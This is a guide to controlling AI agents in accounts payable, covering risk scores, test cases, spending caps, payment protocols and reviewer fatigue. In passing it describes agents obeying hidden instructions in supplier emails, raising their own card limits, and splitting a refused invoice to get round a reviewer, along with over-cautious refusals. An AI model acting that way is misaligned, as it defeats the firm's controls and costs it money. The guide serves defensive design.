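| Budget reallocation, $50,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Recommend |

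A wrong expense code is hard to notice, but it moves no cash, and a bookkeeper can correct it with one entry. Larger entries score higher, so coding a $40,000 machine would score 5 instead of 3 and would need a person's approval.

Invoice matching can be checked against good independent records, but a mistake over a false invoice can result in theft. A successful match shouldn't be enough to release the money. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, argues in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that permission to prepare a payment request shouldn't include the authority to approve and execute it.

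A fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details can divert every payment meant for that supplier until the supplier complains. The agent therefore only reports requests for such changes, and an employee phones the supplier to check them.

Splitting a task can change its score. Suppose the distributor treats repeat stock orders under $1,000, placed with existing suppliers at agreed prices, as a separate task. The amount and deception scores for these orders fall to 0 and the total falls to 2, so the agent can place them itself.

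Whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the cost of undoing it, not on who authorised it (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). Firms often misjudge reversibility by confusing it with approval, but a manager's signature doesn't make a bank transfer any easier to recall. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes making a financial trade and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting the email as reversible. An email that accepts a supplier's price may create a contract, so the distributor should score it as a purchase.

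The points and cut-offs above are judgements, and a firm should adjust them to the losses it can bear. Similar scoring is already in use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, describes how the automation company Dayos scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, including changes to the list of accounts in the ledger, an engineer approves each fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences, but the case study gives no error rate.

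Dayos didn't score whether outsiders gain by deceiving the agent, which matters less for password resets than for invoices.

### Past cases with known answers

The score limits how much authority the agent can be given, but the agent still has to show that it can do the work. The cheapest test uses invoices from months whose books the distributor has already closed. Staff restore the records as they stood when each invoice arrived, so that the agent can't find the answer in a later entry. An accountant should also recheck the old decisions, because the firm may have paid a few duplicate invoices without noticing.

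A random sample would consist almost entirely of easy invoices. If 10 of 500 invoices were faulty, an agent that approved all 500 would be 98% accurate without catching any of the faulty ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test that includes screening supplier invoices, therefore gives the share of faulty invoices caught the same weight as overall accuracy. It also gives the AI system that builds the screening tool no examples of several types of fault. The distributor can do the same by keeping some types of fault secret from whoever writes the agent's instructions.

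Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of each error. Suppose that in 1,000 invoices, one agent makes 20 errors that cost $10 each, and another makes a single error that sends $60,000 to a thief. The second agent is more accurate, at 99.9% against 98%, but its error costs the firm 300 times as much as all of the first agent's errors combined. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as a common pattern with agents, in which most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

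The best hard test cases look routine. In one from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 to a bearings supplier and approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file gives a limit of 100,000, but a later notice cut it to 50,000 four days before the request, so the agent should register the payment and send it to the finance manager for approval. A firm can pair such a case with an otherwise identical one in which the lower limit starts next month. An agent that refuses to approve the payment in both cases is being cautious without reading the dates.

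*TRACE* (2026) contains a similar example, in which an agent checked a $45,000 invoice using an outdated procedure. Company policy required the procurement department to review anything over $25,000, but the procedure still treated invoices under $50,000 as standard. The supplier's record showed that procurement review was required, and the purchase order listed that approval as pending. The agent read both but treated the order as a match because the amounts agreed.

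The test set also needs fraud, such as false invoices, changed bank details and hidden instructions. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated online business, 16 models each paid at least one supplier of a type that cheats after the deal. Of these, 14 also paid suppliers of a type that cheats before the deal, for example by charging a membership fee. Most firms have too few past frauds to test with, so the distributor will have to invent some.

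Staff should run each hard case several times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, so one correct answer from a large model doesn't guarantee the next. Staff should check the agent's steps as well as its answer, since it can reach the right total after opening the wrong file. They should also tell the agent to do something forbidden, to check that the system blocks it.

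### A parallel run, then limited live use

In a parallel run, the agent processes invoices as they arrive, and the firm records its output but doesn't use it. Employees process the same invoices as usual, without seeing the agent's answers. The agent can read the accounting system but can't change it. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) similarly advises finance chiefs to observe their first agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect the business.

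When the agent and the employee disagree, somebody else has to decide which was right, because employees make mistakes too. If they disagree on 4% of invoices and each case takes ten minutes to settle, the distributor will spend about 33 hours a month settling them. It should also recheck some invoices on which they agree, since the same convincing forgery could fool both. Adding made-up fraudulent invoices only to the agent's queue tests the agent without any risk that somebody pays one.

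Parallel running suits invoice matching and expense coding, where the agent's answer doesn't change what arrives next. It works less well for stock orders. If the agent would have ordered 200 more hinges on Monday, the actual stock on Friday doesn't reflect that order, so the firm needs a simulation to estimate its effects. A negotiating agent is even harder to test this way, because a supplier can't reply to an email the agent never sent.

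The distributor can then give the agent a small share of the real work. In the first month, it might prepare 200 invoices under $500 from long-standing suppliers, with an employee checking each one before payment. Even a task that qualifies for more authority should start with a person approving the agent's work. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software company Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that he would want a person to approve AI-prepared entries before considering anything more autonomous.

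GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in a similar way, according to IMDA. It began with its own employees and low-risk systems, allowed only the agents' built-in tools, and prepared further controls before widening access.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent processes 300 invoices in the parallel run without an error. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, and each invoice is an independent trial, the chance of n clean invoices in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

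(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 invoices without an error, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At the distributor, that would mean 50 wrong invoices a month, worth $100,000.

| Clean invoices in a row | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong invoices a month | Value of those invoices |
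|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 | $30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | $10,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 | $2,000 |

The last column shows the full value of the wrong invoices, assuming they are of average size. The loss is usually smaller, because an overcharge may be only a few per cent of the invoice, but the firm loses the whole amount if it pays a false invoice.

The distributor can also use the calculation in reverse. If it will tolerate at most $10,000 of wrong invoices a month, it needs 3,000 invoices without an error, and that many arrive in less than three weeks. A single error in those 3,000 would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 0.16%, or $16,000 a month. That might still be acceptable if the error was small and the firm would have caught it anyway.

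The trials have to be independent, and invoices often aren't. Three hundred invoices from three suppliers with the same layouts are much weaker evidence than 300 from 100 suppliers. Running one invoice ten times tests consistency but counts as only one trial.

Reviewers also have to be able to notice the agent's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the distributor's reviewers notice only half of the agent's errors, the error rate could still be 2% after they find none in 300 invoices, and the amount at risk doubles to $200,000.

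A clean record on ordinary invoices is almost no evidence that an agent can catch fraud. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, so the firm has to count its fraud tests separately. An agent that catches all of 60 varied, invented frauds could still miss up to 5% of similar ones. The distributor would receive about five real frauds a month, so the agent might miss one every four months. Real fraudsters may also use tricks that the testers didn't think of, and no formula can correct for that.

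### Raising authority, withdrawing it and starting again

The firm should write its rules for changing an agent's authority before the pilot starts, while nobody has an interest in the result. The distributor might use these:

| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Raise by one level, up to the task's ceiling | The agent has produced 3,000 clean results in a row, including a month-end, and caught every invented fraud, and staff have time for the checks needed at the new level |
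| Lower at once | Money goes to the wrong account, the agent gets round a control, errors exceed the limit two months running, or staff fall behind with their checks |
| Restart testing | The model, prompt, tools or a connected system changes, approval rules change, or the agent gets a new kind of work |

In *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed system for managing work shared between people and AI, an agent needs three, five or eight successful work cycles to gain more authority, depending on the level, but any team member can lower its authority without asking permission. Bara has not tested these thresholds in the field and describes them as reasoned estimates. Making authority harder to gain than to lose still makes sense, because an unnecessary week of manual checks takes up only staff time, whereas an extra week with a faulty agent may cost the firm money it never recovers.

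A good record shouldn't override the ceiling on an agent's authority. In Bara's scheme, a person must review each output if an error would have serious legal or financial consequences, even when the agent is mature and its work is easy to check.

When the model changes, the count of clean invoices returns to zero, because the old record describes software that the firm no longer uses. A newer model can be worse at a particular task, as some of the bookkeeping scores showed. The distributor should rerun its saved past cases and repeat the parallel run, using the old version in the meantime if the vendor allows it. If the vendor can update the model without notice, rerunning the saved cases every week would help the firm detect a change.

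IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to a prompt than for a new model. This saves effort, but even a small addition to a prompt can have large effects. In the balance-sheet experiment described earlier, showing models where their totals differed made them much worse at noticing contradictory documents. Rerunning the saved cases takes little effort, so the firm can do it after every prompt change and reserve the full parallel run for changes that alter the results or affect how the agent handles money.

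Changes to the firm's own rules are easier to overlook. In the *TRACE* example, the agent followed a procedure that nobody had updated when the approval threshold changed. Whoever changes a limit should also have to update the agent's instructions and add a test case just above the new limit.

The employees who set up an agent shouldn't approve its accounting results, as Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside. The person who championed the agent also shouldn't decide whether to give it more authority, because they will find it hard to judge its errors impartially.

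Lowering an agent's authority works only if people can take over its work. Processing 5,000 invoices a month at five minutes each takes about 417 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. A distributor that has cut those jobs may keep a faulty agent running because it has too few staff to replace it. Bara recommends that staff regularly do some of the work without AI, which maintains their skills but doesn't give the firm enough staff hours. The firm also needs a plan for covering the work, such as borrowing trained staff from other departments or paying small, low-risk invoices last.

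### Whether savings should count

Gartner advises finance chiefs to judge their first agent by its controls instead of its savings. It recommends piloting the agent on a contained task where errors are visible and reversible. The pilot succeeds if people apply the controls consistently, log every failure and fix, and can reconstruct what the agent planned, read and produced in every run. Gartner argues that early pilots are more likely to fail because of unclear controls than poor technology. It offers no figures, but the shops described earlier also had more trouble with missing records and checks than with a lack of clever ideas.

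Part of the case for measuring savings comes from Gartner itself. In May, after surveying 204 finance leaders, Gartner (2026) told finance chiefs to measure AI by the value it delivers and not to mistake activity for impact. A day earlier, Gartner (2026) had reported that 71% of typical finance teams saw little impact from their AI investments. The May advice doesn't strictly conflict with the August advice, because it covers a firm's whole range of AI projects rather than a first agent. But a firm that ignores savings in its first pilot could design excellent controls for an agent that isn't worth using.

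Checking can easily use up the time that an agent saves. If a clerk at the distributor takes five minutes to process an invoice and a reviewer takes three minutes to check the agent's version, the firm saves 167 hours a month. If a proper check takes six minutes, the firm loses 83 hours a month.

Measuring savings is risky because the easiest way to increase them is to check less. Cutting each review from three minutes to 30 seconds would raise the savings from 167 hours to 375, and the pilot would look like a success until a bad invoice got through. The distributor should measure both the savings and whether the controls work, but make working controls a condition for continuing and never give an agent more authority because of its savings. It also needs to time its clerks before the pilot starts, since it can't measure the old process accurately once the agent has replaced it.

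## Limits on spending that the agent cannot change

Once a firm has decided how far an agent may act, it has to make sure the agent can't go further. Suppose the distributor instructs its agent never to pay more than $5,000 without asking a manager. The agent will probably follow this rule most of the time, but it may lose track of it during a long task, or act on a supplier's email claiming that the manager has already agreed to a payment of $7,500. If the bank rejects any payment above $5,000 from the agent's login, the $7,500 payment will fail even if the agent attempts it.

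Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, is designed not to rely on the agent. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires rule-based software to do all the checking, even for a company that uses an agent to communicate.

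A limit in the payment system is still weak if the agent can change it. *Issuing for agents*, from the payments company Stripe, shows how a firm can change a card's spending limit with one short command and the account's secret key. An agent that holds this key can raise its own limit.

Stripe can also let agents create cards. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, so an agent that opened 20 cards could spend $10,000 a day without changing any card's limit. The firm can prevent this by setting a limit for the cardholder, which covers all of that cardholder's cards, but this works only if the agent cannot create new cardholders.

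### One payment, eight checks

Suppose the agent has prepared a $4,800 payment to Hartley Fittings, and has already made payments of $18,000 that day. Before any money leaves the bank, software outside the agent should make these checks:

| Check | What the software does | Result for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Confirms which agent is asking, using a login that no other agent or employee shares | It is the invoice agent |
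| Permitted action | Looks up what this agent may do | It may request payments but not release them |
| Approved payee | Looks for the supplier on a list the agent can't edit | Hartley Fittings is on the list |
| Amount and daily total | Compares both with the caps | $4,800 is below $5,000, and $22,800 is below $25,000 |
| Duplicate | Looks for an earlier payment for the same invoice or goods | There isn't one |
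| Approval | Compares the payee, account and amount with what a manager approved | All three match |
| Release | Sends the money to the account on file, using a program with no language model | The bank accepts the payment |
| Log | Records the request, the checks and the outcome where the agent can't edit them | The record is complete |

The approval should work only once and expire after a day or two. Otherwise the agent could use Monday's approval to send the same amount to the same account again on Thursday. The log should include rejected requests too, because an agent that suddenly has ten payments rejected in an hour may be faulty or under attack.

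The check on the daily total can fail if requests arrive close together. If the agent sends two requests for $4,800 at the same moment, each alone would bring the total to $22,800, but both would bring it to $27,600. The software therefore has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second. Stripe warns that its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. An agent making two $100 purchases a second could spend an extra $6,000 in that time.

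The firm also has to decide what happens if a check doesn't run. Stripe lets a firm's own software approve or decline each card purchase, but applies the card's default rules if the software doesn't reply within two seconds. If the firm hasn't set up this check, Stripe approves the purchase, subject to the card's spending limits, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*. No manager can review a purchase in two seconds, so any human approval has to come before the agent tries to pay.

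### Separating duties between agents

A false invoice can pass all eight checks if one agent can create a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it. Suppose a fraudster's email persuades such an agent to register a company called Northgate Fixings. The agent adds the company to the approved list, approves its invoice for $4,900 and pays it. The payee is on the list, the amount is under the cap and the approval matches exactly. But the agent added the payee and gave the approval itself, so neither check was independent. PYMNTS describes segregation of duties as an emerging rule for finance agents too.

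Giving the three jobs to three agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If they share a login, any of them can do all three jobs, and no one can tell from the log which one acted. If the approving agent reads the same supplier record that the first agent created, it will confirm the false account number. And if both agents use the same model, hidden instructions that fool one are likely to fool the other. Anthropic's shop manager and its AI chief executive shared many weaknesses for this reason.

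Suppose each of two agents misses 10% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false invoices will get past both. But if the second agent misses 80% of the invoices that the first missed, 8% will get past both, and the second agent adds very little protection. A firm can measure this overlap by giving both agents the same invented frauds and counting how many get past both.

Using a different model for the second agent may help, but checking requests against different information is likely to help more. For example, an agent could request a new supplier, an employee could phone the supplier to confirm its bank details, and rule-based software could compare the invoice with the warehouse count. A fraudster would then have to get past checks that don't depend on the email.

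### Calculating the exposure

Exposure is the most money that can be lost before a fault is noticed and stopped. For a faulty payment agent, it is roughly

most the agent can pay in a day × days until somebody stops it

If the distributor caps the agent's spending at $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, and takes three days to notice a fault and stop the agent, it can lose at most 3 × $25,000, or $75,000.

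Without the daily cap, the $5,000 cap on each payment gives much less protection. An agent that makes one payment a minute can make 4,320 payments in three days, which at $5,000 each come to $21.6 million. The distributor's account would probably be empty before then, since its supplier invoices total only $10 million a month. The firm can limit the loss by giving the agent a separate account with, say, $50,000 in it, which only an employee can top up. The agent then can't lose more than $50,000 between top-ups, provided the account has no overdraft.

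The exposure under a daily limit also depends on when the day starts and ends. Stripe's daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. A fault that runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday lasts three days but uses four daily allowances, so with a $25,000 limit the exposure is $100,000. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period would keep it at about $75,000.

The calculation covers only money that goes through the capped system. An agent that can also order goods by email may commit the firm to purchases that do not appear in the payment total until the invoices arrive. The firm needs a separate cap on orders, enforced by the purchasing system.

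### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A limit that doesn't block transactions gives little protection, as the US stockbroker Knight Capital discovered on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm's automated trading system sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software, with no language model.

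When Knight installed new code on its eight order-routing servers, a technician missed one. That server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and signalled the program to stop, and it never retested the program. When 212 customer orders set off the old program, it kept trading after filling them and made more than 4 million trades.

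The unwanted shares began to build up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and it ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. Its monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, so anyone watching it had to remember each limit. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it already had them for some strategies of one trading group.

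Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the firm had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program on those servers too. A firm calculating its exposure should therefore count all the time until the software stops, including the time after somebody notices a problem.

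Knight could also have found the fault before trading began. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. According to the SEC, Knight also had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A distributor can use a similar check that stops all payments if the money sent in a day exceeds the total of the invoices approved for payment. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

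### Cards made for agents

Card limits are the easiest enforced limits for a small firm to set up. With Ramp's agent cards, the agent chooses a fund (a budget the firm has set up) and requests a card number for one purchase. Ramp says the number expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours, whichever comes first, and the log attributes the purchase to the agent acting for a particular user. Ramp's *Cards and funds* explains that the company issues these numbers through Visa Intelligent Commerce, the card network's scheme for agents.

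The cap on each number stops a merchant from charging more than the agent requested, but it doesn't restrain an agent that requests too much. The limit on the fund does, so the firm should set that limit carefully and not rely on the cap for each purchase.

Stripe's cards can stay open for many purchases, with limits per transaction or over a period. The firm can also restrict a card to certain types of merchant, such as airlines and hotels. These categories are fairly broad, so a card that works at hotels works at expensive ones too. Stripe is also letting a limited group of users test controls for individual merchants. In the meantime, a firm can have its own software check the merchant's name during the two-second approval.

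Stripe warns that spending on a card can also exceed the limit, because merchants may add tips and fees after a purchase. If a merchant gets approval for $75 and then charges $92, the firm has to notice the extra $17 and dispute it.

### What a signed authorisation proves

AP2, a protocol Google announced in September 2025, lets a firm set limits on a single task that the companies handling the payment can check. It uses digital records called mandates, each signed with a secret key, and the signature no longer matches if anybody changes the record. Version 0.2 added payments that an agent completes while nobody is present, according to Google.

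Suppose an employee wants an agent to buy 40 boxes of screws from either of two merchants for no more than $1,000. A purchase under AP2 would work roughly like this:

1. A screen outside the agent's control shows the employee the items, merchants and maximum price. The employee approves them, and the software signs two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a record of the exact items and price.
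3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that offer. The payment mandate includes a digital fingerprint of the merchant's record, so nobody can use it to pay for something else.
4. The merchant checks the goods against the employee's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the amount and payee. If everything matches, the payment can proceed.

The mandate can also set a total budget, a range of dates and how often the agent may buy. The signatures prove that somebody with the employee's key, or a provider trusted to obtain the employee's consent, approved those limits, and that nobody has changed them since. They don't prove that the employee read the limits, that the merchant will deliver or that the purchase was wise. If the screws cost $600 elsewhere, an agent that has read a hidden instruction could still pay $1,000 for them, and every signature would be valid.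 The protocol's designers acknowledge that hidden instructions can lead to bad purchases, and they rely on the limits to contain the loss.

A dishonest or faulty agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 requires the agent's ordinary software, the part without a language model, to prevent this. But payment companies may choose whether to reject overlapping requests. If they accept them, five purchases under a $1,000 mandate could cost $5,000. A firm should ask its provider which company tracks the purchases made under each mandate, and test the answer by trying two small purchases under the same one.

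The rules are still developing. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure sign-in, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. Mastercard has contributed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. The log would help settle a dispute, but it wouldn't improve a poor purchasing decision. AP2 started with card payments, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work. A distributor that pays most suppliers by transfer therefore still needs limits at its bank and in its accounting system.

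### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Closing the agent's window may not stop it. The distributor should first block the program that releases payments, then freeze the agent's cards and cancel its logins and access keys. It also has to cancel transfers already scheduled at the bank and tell suppliers which orders it wants to withdraw. Any member of the finance staff should be able to stop the agent without permission, but restarting it should require a manager's approval.

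An agent's access may not expire on its own. Ramp's login for agents that make purchases from a command line expires only after 24 hours without use, so an active agent can stay logged in indefinitely. Ramp also describes copying the login file to whichever computer runs the agent. Deleting one copy would leave the others, so the firm has to cancel the agent's access.

Freezing a card doesn't stop purchases the card issuer has already approved. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, merchants usually collect the money for these purchases within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. If an agent has $3,000 of approved purchases outstanding when somebody freezes its card, the firm should expect to pay for them unless the merchants cancel.

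The firm can dispute some card charges afterwards. Stripe sends a dispute to the card network only once the firm submits it, which the firm must do within 110 days after the transaction clears. The dispute may fail if the agent bought exactly what it was authorised to buy. Bank transfers are harder to recover, as the section on payment fraud explained.

A bookkeeper can't always correct the ledger by simply reversing the agent's entries. Suppose the agent intended to pay Hartley Fittings $4,800 but sent the money to a thief. Its entry debited accounts payable and credited cash. Reversing that entry would correctly restore the debt, but would also show $4,800 in cash that the firm no longer has. The bookkeeper should instead credit accounts payable and debit a claim for the stolen money, or a loss if the firm is unlikely to recover it. The original entry should stay in the books so that anyone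 can follow what happened.

The firm should practise the whole procedure with a small test payment and time it. If the only person who can cancel the bank login is away at weekends, a fault noticed on Saturday morning could continue until Monday.

### When limits are too tight

Tight limits also block legitimate purchases. Ramp's agent cards don't support subscriptions or other merchant charges to a stored card, and they don't work with 3D Secure, an extra identity check that affects online purchases in Europe, the UK, India, Japan and elsewhere. They are also blocked for 13 categories of merchant, including drugstores and computer network services, according to Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*. If staff respond by giving the agent an ordinary company card, the firm ends up with less control than before.

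Suppose the distributor's agent normally makes 12 payments a day, averaging $2,000. Cutting its daily cap from $25,000 to $10,000 would lower the three-day exposure from $75,000 to $30,000, but an employee would have to handle seven of the 12 payments. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, that costs about $5,900 a year. On average, the lower cap saves money only if the yearly chance of a fault that reaches the full limit is above about 13%. A firm that couldn't survive a $75,000 loss might reasonably pay for the lower cap anyway.

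Finding and stopping faults sooner may be cheaper. If somebody compares the agent's payments with the approved invoices every day and can stop the agent at once, the exposure under the original cap falls from $75,000 to about $25,000 without blocking any valid payments. On unusually busy days, a manager can raise the cap for a few hours, as long as the payment system restores the old limit automatically.

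## Human review of an agent's work

A payment can pass all the checks in the previous section and still be wrong. The software will release $4,800 to Hartley Fittings if the payee, account and amount match the manager's approval, even if the contract price was $4,200. To catch that kind of error, someone has to review the agent's work, and the distributor has to decide when to review it, how much to review and who should do it.

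### Four forms of review

| Form of review | What happens | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A person checks each payment before the money leaves | Wrong payees, prices and accounts, in time to stop them | Anything the documents don't show, or that a hurried reviewer overlooks |
| Review of exceptions | A person checks only the cases that the agent or a rule has flagged | Known problems, such as a short delivery | Every error that nothing flagged |
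| Random checks afterwards | A person checks a sample of finished work | Common errors, including those the agent was confident about | Most rare errors |
| Independent reconciliation | Somebody who neither runs the agent nor approves its payments compares the ledger with the bank statement | Missing, duplicated or altered payments | Payments that match the bank but went to the wrong account in the ledger, or that the firm never owed |

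Random checks and reconciliation usually find a bad payment after the money has gone, but they can still prevent the next one. The person who reconciles should get the bank statement directly from the bank, because an agent that supplies both the statement and the firm's own records could make them match.

Exception review saves the most time, but it can catch only errors in the items the agent flags. Suppose 50 of the distributor's 5,000 monthly invoices are wrong, and the agent flags 400 invoices, including 35 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the flagged invoices finds 28 and misses the other 22. More careful reading wouldn't have caught 15 of those 22, because the agent never flagged them.

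An agent also can't flag a mistake it hasn't recognised, as happened with the model that found two zero balances and concluded that nothing was missing, so ordinary software should add its own flags. ITWeb recommends a second approval for any agent-prepared invoice above a set value or supplier-risk threshold, whatever the agent recommends. It also rules out lighter review for new suppliers and first-time types of transaction.

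### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer checking the Hartley invoice needs the invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse count. The screen should also show the proposed entry, which debits stock and credits accounts payable for $4,800, and the accounting rule behind it, such as the rule that goods bought for resale count as stock. Finance chiefs and accountants interviewed by CFO Upside want a similar trail from the agent's output back to the transaction and the rule, and a reviewer who understands the calculation.

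Reviewers can't rely on the agent's explanation in place of the documents. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims. Reviewers also lose some of the usual warning signs. An unsure junior accountant often writes hesitantly and leaves gaps in the logic, according to Accountants Daily's *When the draft becomes the truth*, whereas an AI draft reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. The agent's references can be wrong too. In the balance-sheet experiment described earlier, about half of one model's correct entries cited the wrong documents.

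The reviewer must also be free to refuse approval. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that nobody will stop a doubtful action if they would be penalised for it. A firm can penalise refusals without meaning to, for example by judging reviewers on how many invoices they clear in a day.

When a reviewer refuses a payment, the payment software should also block the underlying order until a person clears it. Agents are designed to look for another route after somebody denies them permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use agents to write software. A purchasing agent might resubmit a refused $4,800 invoice as two invoices for $2,400 each.

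Finally, the reviewer needs enough time. The distributor receives about 250 invoices per working day. At six minutes each, checking them all takes 25 hours of work per day, which is more than three people can do. A single reviewer would have less than two minutes per invoice.

### How approval becomes a formality

A reviewer with too little time starts to approve work without reading it, a habit researchers call approval fatigue. After a few weeks in which nearly every invoice is fine, approving the next one unread seems reasonable, and on most days nothing goes wrong to correct the habit.

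Programmers' use of AI agents shows how human review can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions go ahead without asking them, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A finance equivalent would be a button marked "Approve payment run: 63 invoices, $126,000", with no details that would help the reviewer spot a false invoice.

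A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent works well. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Before the distributor counts 3,000 approved invoices towards a higher authority level, it should have someone recheck a sample.

Sending more work to a tired reviewer can make the firm less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20% reliability. When software sent the reviewer all 125 actions by a coding agent, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest, 42% got through. This pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, and the simulation used no real reviewers, so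 the percentages don't transfer to an accounts office.

Attackers could exploit the same weakness. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the software escalated most routine actions. A fraudster could, for example, send a firm dozens of slightly odd but harmless invoices before the false one.

But less frequent approval doesn't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works when a person is watching an agent write a program, but is less useful for an agent that processes invoices overnight.

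### How often people catch automated errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles invoice checking. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew where every error was. Participants caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply a rule printed on the screen.

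That last result matters most for bookkeeping, where models often put the right amount in the wrong account. Every figure in such an entry matches the invoice, so a reviewer has to apply the accounting rule to see the error. The participants weren't accountants, and accountants should do better. But more than half of the suggestions counted in the results were wrong, and a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred invoices may find it harder to stay alert.

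Training doesn't remove the bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions cut correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

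Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among US military cadets. In both studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. The rates aren't comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

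*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it involved experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. A bookkeeper checking the firm's own suppliers has more reason to be careful than an online worker, but the radiologists were also doing familiar work.

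There is less evidence from accounting itself. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), the Stanford–MIT study mentioned earlier, used records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the software reported low confidence, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even then. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) describes a pilot experiment in which people who received AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. A firm can improve its average accuracy this way and still miss errors that the software introduces.

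This problem predates language models. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment in which audit staff judged a client's risks less accurately when they worked from prefilled documents. An agent's draft is also a prefilled document, and it may look more finished than a file carried over from last year.

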